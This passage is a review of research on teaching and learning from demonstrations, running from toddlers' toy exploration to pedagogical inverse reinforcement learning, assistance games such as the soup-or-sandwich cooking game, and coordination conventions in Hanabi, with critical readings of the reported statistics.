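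In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) repeated the first experiment with 77 American two-year-olds and a felt toy suited to smaller hands. After a complete lesson, the children spent 66 per cent of their play on the function the adult had shown, against 48 per cent after an interrupted lesson and 47 per cent after an accident. They also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups. Total play time did not differ.

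Shneidman and colleagues then asked whether children learn this response from being taught a lot. They compared 30 children from an American city with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults seldom teach small children directly. The children either had a lesson or watched an adult press the same part of the toy absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. The Mayan children tried 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, while the American children tried 2.9 and 5.5. The effect of the lesson did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, older Mayan children spent 85 per cent of their play on the function they had been taught and younger ones 49 per cent, so experience may still play a part, though these percentages come from only 17 children.

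The most recent large replication had more mixed results. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian children between four and six with a new toy that also had four functions. They varied which function the adult showed, so the results could not depend on anything special about the squeak. Children who had a complete lesson found an average of 0.72 other functions, by coincidence the same figure as in 2011, while those whose lesson was interrupted by the adult found 1.34.

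Zsoldos and Király's planned test compared the number of functions the taught children found with the number found by the other three experimental groups. The difference was not significant (p = 0.044) because they had tightened the threshold to account for running two such tests. In a separate analysis, the taught children found significantly fewer functions than children who had no demonstration (p = 0.010). They also tried fewer kinds of action (4.44, against about 6 in the other groups), and this difference was significant in both tests. Children in all groups played for about five minutes. The narrowing of exploration therefore looks more reliable than the shorter play that Bonawitz and colleagues found in their first experiment.

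Zsoldos and Király added a condition in which the children found a function on their own. The adult then briefly took the toy away, praised the child and said that this was how the toy could be played with. Like the taught children, these children then spent just over half their play on that function, but they did not explore significantly less than children who had no demonstration. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function in the conditions that required it, so the children in those groups may have been slightly keener explorers.

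Zsoldos and Király present this as evidence that teaching and exploration can complement each other. It also fits the original model, because an adult who praises whatever the child happens to find has not chosen that function over others, so the child learns little from her silence about the rest. Zsoldos and Király also cite work in which a knowledgeable adult taught children about the toy by asking them a question instead of showing them what it did, without reducing their exploration.

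The adult's words may matter less when a toy offers little to discover. In *Flexible Minds in Context*, an undergraduate thesis, Sebree (2026) showed 220 children a simple light. An adult on video said either that this was how her toy worked or that she wondered how it worked. The wording did not affect the share of play that children spent on the action they had seen. It changed how many other things they tried only when the light came on unexpectedly, after someone waved a finger over it without touching it.

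None of these measures shows directly what the children believed. Shneidman and colleagues point out that a child might conclude from a lesson that the toy has one function, that this function is the most fun, or that this is how one is supposed to play with it. A child who drew the last conclusion would explore less without believing anything false about the toy. The wording in the Hungarian study, about how the toy "can be played with", is consistent with that interpretation. In the 2011 experiment, the adult talked about how the toy worked and then asked the children to figure it out, so they were less likely to feel that they should not touch the other parts. Slightly older children also seem to take such lessons as information about the toy, since they think less of a teacher who shows them one function of a toy that turns out to have four.

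## Showing and doing: demonstrations meant to teach a reward

In the toy experiments, adults taught children facts about an object. People also teach each other what to aim for and what to avoid, often by carrying out a task while someone watches. In 2016, Ho and colleagues extended the model of teaching by examples to demonstrations, using the case of cooking a chicken. Someone cooking alone just washes their hands, but someone cooking in front of a novice may make a point of washing where the novice can see it, to show that raw meat should not touch other food.

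Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs normally assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task, not trying to teach it. Ho and colleagues asked whether people act differently when they are showing a task rather than just doing it, and whether an ordinary IRL program learns more from people who are showing.

### How the model chooses a demonstration

Ho and colleagues call their model pedagogical inverse reinforcement learning, although it describes a teacher. The only learner in it is the literal learner the teacher has in mind.

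As described earlier, the program starts from how a Boltzmann-rational person would behave under each candidate reward function R. It keeps only paths up to a set length that such a person might plausibly take, because a grid with four moves per step can have more than four million paths of 11 steps. The probability of a whole path j is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P_doing(j | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

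Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a literal learner's beliefs, with all the reward functions equally likely at the start. The teacher then shows each path with probability proportional to the learner's belief in the true reward function after seeing that path, raised to the power α.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove that such a teacher can prefer one of two equally short paths. Their grid is three squares wide and two high. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. Someone heading for X can go left then up, or up then left.

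The proof uses inequalities, but a simple numerical example shows why it works. Suppose someone who is just doing the task is three times as likely to choose each move that brings the goal closer as each move that doesn't. They can choose any of the four directions on every square, walking into a wall wastes a move, and entering the wrong corner ends the attempt. A person who wants X then goes left or up with probability 3/8 each, and enters X on the next move with probability 1/2, so each path has a probability of 3/16.

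A person who wants Y also goes up with probability 3/8, because up is on the way to Y. Turning left into X would then be a mistake, with probability 1/6, so the whole path has probability 1/16. Going left and then up would take two mistakes, with probability 1/8 × 1/6, or 1/48.

| Path | Probability if the person wants X | Probability if the person wants Y | Literal learner's belief in X | How often a teacher of X shows it, α = 1 | How often a teacher of X shows it, α = 4 |
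|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up (to X) | 3/16 | 1/48 | 0.90 | 45% | 67% |
| Up, then left (to X) | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 32% |
| Up, then right (to Y) | 1/16 | 3/16 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Right, then up (to Y) | 1/48 | 3/16 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.01% |

Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either path. A teacher prefers to go left first, because both moves on that path are evidence that the goal is not Y, while on the other path only the last move is.

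The table also shows that at α = 1 a teacher of X walks to Y more than one time in six. This happens because the teacher's rule depends only on what the learner will infer, not on whether the path accomplishes the task. Ho and colleagues later replaced it with a rule that includes both.

### People taking the clearer route

The first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals, marked with symbols. The & goal was above and to the right of the start, and the # goal was in the lower right corner. Someone who goes right and then up to & at first seems to be heading for #, so the model favours going up first.

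Sixty people took part on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and Ho and colleagues analysed data from 59 of them. There were nine rounds, three for each goal, and everyone knew where the goal was in each round. People in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching it. The experimenters told people in the "Show" group that their bonus would depend on how well a partner did after seeing their moves without knowing the goal.

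For & and the third goal, %, Ho and colleagues counted how many of the three routes entered the goal from the side that best distinguished it from the others. The Show group averaged 1.82 and the Do group 1.05 (p < 0.001). The model predicted no difference for #, but the Show group took more routes to it that changed direction more than once (0.83 against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest people swerved to make it clearer that they were then heading straight for the goal.

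This experiment shows only how teachers behave. Arriving at the goal reveals where it is, so a partner who watched to the end would not have needed the hints in the route. People trying to show the goal still took the less informative route about two times in five.

### Coloured tiles

In the second experiment, the learner would need to use the lesson somewhere else. People crossed a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe (0 points). Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. The grid did not show which colours were dangerous.

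Ho and colleagues recruited another 60 people and analysed the data from 58, with 29 in each group. After practising with all eight reward functions, everyone played a round with each one, knowing which colours were safe. The Do group just earned points. The Show group also earned points, but the experimenters told them that another person would watch their moves and apply what they learned to a different grid. The points that person earned would be added to the Show participant's own bonus.

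| What people did | Show group | Do group |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, once on one | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Entropy is zero for someone who steps on only one colour and rises as steps spread more evenly over several. All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). People in the Do group took efficient routes, while those in the Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

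The looping makes sense given how a literal learner updates its beliefs. Suppose someone can step onto a white or an orange tile, and both are equally good for reaching the goal. If orange is safe, a person just doing the task steps on it half the time. If it is dangerous, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 does so only 12 per cent of the time. A literal learner that starts from even odds and sees one step onto orange gives "orange is safe" a probability of 81 per cent, which rises to 95 per cent after a second step and 99 per cent after a third. Looping back doesn't help the person reach the goal, but each new step onto orange gives the learner more evidence that it is safe.

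The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80). Steps carried no penalty and the demonstrators knew which colours were safe, so they could teach without losing points. The experiment therefore does not show how much people would give up in order to teach.

Ho and colleagues also fitted both models to the routes. The ordinary planning model described the Do group better, and the pedagogical model described the Show group better, even when the ordinary model could treat odd routes as random behaviour. They fitted the Show group separately for each reward function. The best value of α, the teacher's selectivity, was 1 for five of the eight functions, 5 for another, and 10 and 20 for the remaining two. These estimates are rough because other parameters varied as well, but they differ by a factor of 20 for the same 29 people teaching on the same grid.

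### Weighing the task against the lesson

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the choice among whole paths with step-by-step planning. Their teacher keeps track of its position on the grid and also of what a literal learner currently believes. For each step it receives

task points + κ × (increase in the learner's belief in the true reward function)

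where κ is how much the teacher cares about teaching. At κ = 0, the teacher just does the task.

This removes the oddity in the two-goal grid, because a teacher that walks into the wrong corner loses the points for the right one. It also explains looping without requiring a list of every long path in advance. When a teacher returns to a square, the learner's belief has changed, so the best next step may differ from the one the teacher took before. The model can also handle tasks in which moves have uncertain results.

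In *Communication in Action*, a longer account of this work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) fitted this model to each person in the tile experiment. The improvement over ordinary planning was highly significant for the Show group but not significant for the Do group (p = 0.15). The weight on teaching averaged 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group. At a weight of 5.31, taking a learner from even belief over the eight reward functions to certainty in the true one is worth about 4.6 points (5.31 × 7/8), nearly half as much as reaching the goal. The Do group's weight probably reflects noise more than a wish to teach, since including it barely improved the fit.

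### An ordinary algorithm learns more from showing

To test whether these demonstrations were better to learn from, Ho and colleagues gave them to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the reward function under which the observed moves are most probable. It treats every demonstrator as someone doing the task. It searches by giving each kind of tile a numerical weight and gradually adjusting the weights, rather than by choosing from the list of eight reward functions.

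The algorithm learned weights closer to the true ones from the Show group's routes than from the Do group's. The same was true of routes generated by the two models. The algorithm was a literal learner in both cases, so all of this gain comes from the demonstrators' choices. A programmer could get it by asking people to show the task, without changing the learning algorithm.

Ho and colleagues may have helped the algorithm by not letting it give a positive weight to any tile except the goal. Someone who circles on orange tiles instead of going to the goal looks a lot like someone who earns points there. Without this restriction, the algorithm might have wrongly learned from the loops that orange tiles earn points.

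In their 2020 analysis, Ho and colleagues found the same advantage with Bayesian learners that did choose among the eight reward functions. They gave the participants' routes to a literal learner, a pedagogical learner and one that was unsure whether it was watching a lesson. All three believed more strongly in the true reward function after watching the Show group than after watching the Do group. The unsure learner also assigned the Show group a higher probability of trying to teach, but only by about 0.09, so the routes alone were weak evidence of who was teaching.

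### Telling people that they are watching a lesson

A learner can gain more by expecting the demonstrator to teach. The choice between a white and an orange tile works like the choice between pavement and grass in the garden. When the demonstrator steps onto white, a literal learner gives "orange is dangerous" a probability of 64 per cent, while a pedagogical learner that assumes α = 4 gives it 96 per cent. A literal learner most needs help with dangerous colours, because a demonstrator can show that a colour is dangerous only by staying off it.

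Ho and colleagues measured both gains in people. They showed each of the 464 routes from the tile experiment to four new people, and each person saw only one route. They told two of the four that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe and dangerous. They did not tell the other two this. Everyone then judged whether each of the three colours was safe and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one.

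| | Odds of a right answer | Confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Route came from the Show group | × 1.5 | + 3.34 |
| Observer heard that it was a lesson | × 1.14 | + 3.57 |

Ho and colleagues describe the first column as increases in accuracy "by 1.5 times" and "by 1.14 times", but the figures come from a logistic regression and multiply the odds of being right. A learner who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time would be right about 82 per cent of the time with a route from the Show group, and about 77 per cent with the instruction alone. The teacher's choice therefore improved accuracy roughly three times as much as the learner's expectation did, and the effect of the expectation was only just significant (p < 0.05).

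The instruction raised confidence as much as the better routes did, but it improved accuracy far less. It was false for half the people who heard it, because their route came from someone in the Do group. Neither accuracy nor confidence showed an interaction between the instruction and the kind of route (p = 0.52 and p = 0.51), so there is no sign that the false instruction harmed people's answers, and it apparently raised their confidence just as the true one did.

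This evidence that misplaced trust is harmless is weaker than it may appear, because counting right answers misses overconfidence, as it did with the two items a and b. Milli and Dragan later used the same routes to test machine learners that made the wrong assumption about the demonstrator.

In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the pedagogical learner also put more probability on the right answers than the literal learner did. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) also combined the two gains in simulated robots that move blocks, in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*.

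### When showing has a price

Ho and colleagues followed the tile experiment with a task in which people could lose points by teaching. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person two squares instead of one, which could take them safely over a red tile. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times in four, and in others they were weak and worked one time in four.

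Of the 80 participants, the 41 in the Show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell strong jumpers from weak ones. They jumped about 0.7 more times per round than the Do group, and their jumps were more likely to risk landing on a red tile.

The risky jumps suggest that people teach with the expectation that learners will reason about their intentions. A learner who only counted how often jumps succeeded would learn as much from a safe jump as from a risky one, so the teacher would have no reason to risk 10 points. But a learner who reasons about intentions can learn more from a risky jump, because nobody would try to leap over a red tile without expecting the leap to work. The model predicted the extra risky jumps only when the teacher assumed a learner who reasons about intentions.

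Another 320 people each watched one demonstrator play all 16 rounds. Watching someone from the Show group more than doubled the odds of judging the jumpers correctly. Hearing that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no difference to accuracy (p = 0.90) or to confidence.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction could add little because there were only two possible answers and the Show group's routes were already so much better. The kind of evidence probably matters as well. When someone jumps two squares, the odds that they are a strong rather than a weak jumper triple, whatever they meant by jumping. But avoiding an orange tile is informative only because of the person's reasons for avoiding it.

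Studies of children show the effect of the learner's expectation more clearly, because the demonstration stays the same and only its apparent purpose changes. Ho and colleagues applied their model to an experiment by Butler and Markman. Three- and four-year-olds watched an adult tidy up some paperclips and a wooden block called a "blicket". The block landed on the paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either seemed to drop the block by accident and said "Oops!", put it there on purpose without addressing the child, or told the child to look before putting it there.

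The children then received other blickets and more paperclips. Four-year-olds who had been told to look explored the blickets more and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. The accident and the deliberate but unexplained action had about the same effect. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In the model, the same action is much stronger evidence of magnetism to a child who thinks the adult meant to show it than to one who thinks the adult was only tidying up. The new blickets were not magnetic, so the children who learned most from the demonstration also spent the most effort looking for a property these blocks did not have.

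## The cooking game: a robot that expects to be taught

In the tile experiment and the toy studies, a learner watched someone act and then used the lesson alone. A household robot would often have to learn while helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game for two players. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did. Later papers, including Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's, call this an assistance game.

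The shared reward fixes a flaw in the simplest use of IRL, where the robot adopts the reward function it infers. If it inferred that a person values coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's only aim is to maximize the person's reward, so it has to learn what she values in order to help her. Because she also does better when the robot understands her, she has a reason to teach, without the separate weight on teaching (κ) that Ho and colleagues put into their model.

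### Why an expert's demonstration can be the wrong one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects such an expert would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's output is then worth 4.1 more to her, which far exceeds the 0.02 she gives up on her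 own turn.

Over both turns, starting with staples gives her 92(1 − θ), starting with paperclips gives her 92θ, and making one of each gives her 51. Making one of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that acting like an expert is not always the best reply to a robot that expects an expert.

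The gain is small. Only about 11 per cent of possible preferences fall in that range, and averaged over all preferences the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3. The whole gain comes from the person, because the robot would respond to each of her choices the same way whether it expected an expert or a teacher.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger case, in which a person steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time and the robot then acted alone from a random square. A square's reward depended on its distance from 3 or 10 landmarks. Both players knew where the landmarks were, but only the person knew what each was worth. The robot was a literal learner running a standard IRL algorithm. One simulated person collected as much reward as possible. The other also tried to keep her path's contact with the landmarks close to what the robot would expect on average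 from someone with her reward function.

In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The teacher visited both of the good areas, and the robot learned a much better map of the reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward in the second half after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, and the reward function it inferred was closer to the true one (p < 0.0001 for each measure). The simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot learned, which few real users would have.

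Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person made some mistakes. If it assumed she moved at random, it learned nothing from her path. If it assumed she never erred, many reward functions predicted the same path, and she had no way to show which was hers.

### When the robot expects a lesson

The robot on the grid assumed its teacher was an ordinary expert. The two can do better if the robot also knows that she is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to compute the best pair of strategies, but only for players who can coordinate perfectly before the person finds out what she wants. They left for future work how two independent players would arrive at those strategies.

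Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. In their version, the person sees what the robot is about to do and then picks her own action a with probability

P(a | s, b, r, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a, r; θ))

where s is the state of the world, b is what the robot currently believes about her goal, r is the robot's action and θ is her real goal. This is the formula from ordinary IRL with one change. The value Q now covers everything the team can expect to achieve, including what the robot will do once it has interpreted her action. The robot then applies Bayes' rule with the same formula as its likelihood:

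new belief in θ ∝ P(a | s, b, r, θ) × old belief in θ

The two equations depend on each other, because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on which actions are valuable to her under each goal. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point where the two agree, working backwards from the last step of the task, and call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Unlike the teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model, the person here does not value the robot's correct beliefs for their own sake, so she corrects a mistake only if it would spoil the work.

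In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially thinks salad is more likely. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot fails to infer that she wants soup. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it switches to soup. The person does the same things in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them. In the paperclip example, the robot's interpretation made no difference.

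Fisac and colleagues then computed how often a pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot considered all four equally likely at first. They compared a pair playing the equilibrium with a standard pair, in which the person acts as if she were alone and the robot expects her to.

| How reliably the person picks good actions | Standard pair | Pair in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
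| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that teaching hardly helps. At β = 5, the pair in equilibrium does better than a standard pair whose human never makes a mistake. These results are calculated rather than observed in people, and the model assumes that the human can work out what the robot believes.

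### Soup or sandwich

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made such games much easier to solve. Their cooking game shows most clearly how an action becomes a signal. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The person wants one of these dishes but cannot tell the robot which. On each turn, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 point if they make exactly the dish she wants, and 0 otherwise.

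In both solutions, the robot starts with meat, which belongs in either dish. In the standard solution, the person plans as if she were cooking alone. If she wants soup, she could sensibly start with any of the three ingredients, and if she wants a sandwich, with meat or bread. She picks among these at random. If she makes bread, the probability the robot gives to her wanting a sandwich rises only from 1/2 to 3/5, so it may well guess wrong.

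When both players take each other into account, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but the robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich. In a two-turn game, the pair has four moves and a sandwich needs only three, so they can still finish it if she waits. Soup needs all four moves, so she can't wait if she wants soup.

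Finding this solution used to take a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had turned the game into a problem for a single planner, which at each step chooses an action for the robot and a rule listing what the person would do for each recipe she might want. With three ingredients, each player has four possible moves, so four recipes allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules. Combined with the robot's four moves, this gives the planner 1,024 options at every step, and each further recipe multiplies that number by four.

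Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner can skip the rules because the person knows what she wants. The planner works backwards from the end of the game using a Bellman update, which calculates the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow. When it reaches a given step, it has already worked out the robot's possible plans for the rest of the game, including how the robot would respond to each thing the person might do. For each recipe, it can therefore calculate how well each of her moves would turn out and fill in the one she would choose. It then has to compare only the robot's four moves. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds the best pair of strategies. It also works for a person who makes mistakes, because the planner can fill in the probability of each of her moves instead of the best one.

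With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with six recipes in about a third of a second. Large games still need approximate methods.

Malik and colleagues compared the two solutions on games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes. The pair whose members took each other into account always cooked the right dish, while the standard pair failed up to half the time.

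### When only one of them expects teaching

In each pair above, the person and the robot correctly modeled each other. Malik and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The person was either a pedagogical or a literal teacher, and either never erred or was Boltzmann-rational ("noisy" in the table), which made four kinds of person. The robot planned for one of these kinds, sometimes the wrong one. The table gives the share of games in which the pair cooked the right dish.

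| The person | Robot expects a rational pedagogical teacher | Robot expects a noisy pedagogical teacher | Robot expects a rational literal teacher | Robot expects a noisy literal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical, rational | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 |
| Pedagogical, noisy | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| Literal, rational | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

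The person's behaviour affects success far more than the robot's assumption about it. Averaged over the four robots, teaching raises the success rate from 70 to 94 per cent when the person is rational and from 41 to 91 per cent when she is noisy. Averaged over the four people, three of the robots succeed 76 or 77 per cent of the time and the fourth 66 per cent. A robot that expected a person who never erred and did not teach still cooked the right dish every time with a rational person who taught.

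Noise does much less damage when the person is teaching. A noisy teacher loses about three percentage points compared with a rational teacher, while a noisy literal person loses 29 compared with a rational literal person. A likely reason is that a Boltzmann-rational person rarely makes a mistake she considers serious. The teacher takes into account the harm of misleading the robot, so she seldom does it. The literal person sees no harm in an ambiguous move, so she makes such moves freely. Real people's mistakes may not follow this pattern, in which case the advantage of teaching would be smaller.

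With a noisy literal person, the robot that expects teaching succeeds in 35.7 or 40.9 per cent of games, which is 7 to 13 percentage points below the correctly matched robot's 48.4 per cent. The opposite mistake can be worse. A robot that expects a noisy literal teacher loses about a quarter of its games with a rational pedagogical one, probably because it treats her signals as possible slips. If the robot is unsure which of the two noisy people it is working with, on these figures it does better to expect teaching unless it is at least 74 per cent sure that she is not teaching. In the two-item example scored by log loss, the learner needed to be 78 per cent sure that the teacher *was* selective before assuming it. The difference comes partly from the task and partly from the score, since the success rate, unlike log loss, doesn't penalise harmless overconfidence.

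Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.43 to 0.50 around most of the lower figures, about what any series of successes and failures with those averages would produce. The spreads show how much single games vary, not how precisely the averages were estimated. That precision depends on the number of games, which they do not give. If each cell had 100 games, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.

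One result suggests that some of the gaps come from luck or imperfect planning. When the person was rational and literal, the robot that wrongly expected a rational pedagogical teacher scored higher (0.743) than the robot that modeled her correctly (0.698). A robot that predicts a person correctly and plans perfectly cannot do worse, on average, than one that predicts her wrongly. This gap must therefore have one of those two causes, and it is not evidence that expecting a teacher helps when the person isn't teaching.

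Malik and colleagues also tried ten versions of the person, including some who occasionally acted at random and some who tended to do nothing. The latter are a hard test because the pair uses waiting to send a message. Across these variations, pairs still did much better when the person taught.

### Twelve people and two robots

All of these people were simulated. To see whether real people would teach, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 participants aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant played four on-screen cooking games with each of two virtual robots, one that expected to be taught and one that used standard IRL. Every game had three ingredients and two turns, and the robot moved first. The four games had two, three, four and five possible recipes.

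The robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the advantage appeared only with five. Each robot played just 12 games at that level, so a few lucky or unlucky dishes could have changed the result substantially. Malik and colleagues claim "strong evidence" in their appendix, but their main text more accurately calls the study very preliminary.

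Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, and 9 found it easier to work with. But the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would only watch them do the task. These labels may have influenced both how people played and which robot they liked. They also meant that the robots didn't have to work out whether the person intended to teach them, as a robot in a real kitchen would.

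Many participants said afterwards that they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most people did this, the study mainly compared two robots facing a person who teaches, and the simulations suggest that a literal robot can do well with such a person. This would explain why the robots differed so little when there were few recipes to tell apart.

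### A person learned from data

The equilibrium includes a theory of how people act, and that theory can be wrong for reasons unrelated to teaching. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *AssistanceZero*, when they applied assistance games to building houses in the video game Minecraft. Their game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. They fixed a model of the human player, then trained an assistant to be as useful as possible to it, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

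The study compared eight models of the player. Two were trained only to earn reward, one of them by a method that approximates Boltzmann-rational behaviour. These two predicted people's actions badly, and they finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other player models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

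Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the chosen assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the chosen assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When someone broke one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, it often went on to remove the others. It was drawing an inference from a correction, much as the robot did from a missing handful of spinach. The assistant was not programmed to do this, but learned it by playing with a model that built more like people do.

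### Blue for red

A robot that expects to be taught can still misunderstand a person who is teaching it, because the game may have more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Most people would press the blue button for the blue object. But if she thinks the robot will take the blue button as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should then fetch red. Either code works perfectly if both players share it, and the equations don't favour the obvious one.

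In the cooking game, the robot can be right about how helpful a person is and still be wrong about what her signals mean. In a two-turn game where the robot starts with meat, a person who makes no mistakes could add bread, instead of waiting, to ask for a sandwich, and still use tomatoes to ask for soup. Or she could wait to ask for a sandwich and add bread to ask for soup. Each of these codes gets the right dish every time, as does the one in the published solution. But if she adds bread because she wants a sandwich, and the robot takes bread to mean soup, it adds tomatoes and ruins the sandwich.

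Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle such cases by converging on the most salient option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. They suggest that robots will need to account for this but leave the method open. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves do not converge this way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the other pays 0.9. A program that trains with itself settles on one of the nine, and then usually fails when paired with a separately trained program, which has probably settled on a different one. Two strangers who think about each other's position should choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

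Hu and colleagues found the same failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Programs trained by one leading method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partner, but 2.52 with programs trained separately by the same method. In one mismatched pair, a program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

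Their remedy, other-play, trains a program with partners for whom the colours have been shuffled, so that a private meaning for a particular colour is useless. Together with an extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, it raised the score between separately trained programs to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with a program trained this way, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a conventional program, averaging 9.15. Removing arbitrary codes therefore helped people too, although they still scored much lower with the program than separately trained programs did with each other.

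People also have their own codes, which a program can't derive from the rules. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured these codes in Hanabi by comparing how often plays failed with how often they should fail if the player knew only what the hints literally guarantee. Players on an online platform, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, failed 26 percentage points less often than this literal prediction. Fukushima and Puphal compared them with programs built in levels, from one that learned to take hints only literally to others that inferred more and more from them. The first-level program beat the literal prediction by under 2 points and the fifth-level program by about 22.

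Most of the remaining difference came from a few rare situations, especially hints that refer to a card other than the one they touch. After a colour hint of this kind, the human players beat the literal prediction by 61 points and the fifth-level program by 14. The programs did not arrive at this convention as they went up the levels. The fifth-level program still played better, averaging 24.16 against 18.52 for the human games, so a partner can be very good at the game and still miss what a person means by a hint.

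A robot could avoid the problem by learning the code that people around it already use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) found in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that adding a small amount of imitation to a program's training made it much more likely to adopt a group's existing convention in simulated traffic, communication and team tasks.

Where there is no existing code, the person and the assistant have to create one as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods with a guarantee for this case. The person's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only what she does and, afterwards, how much reward the pair earned. In the paper's solution, the person rarely changes her code, and the assistant adapts quickly to the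 one she is using.

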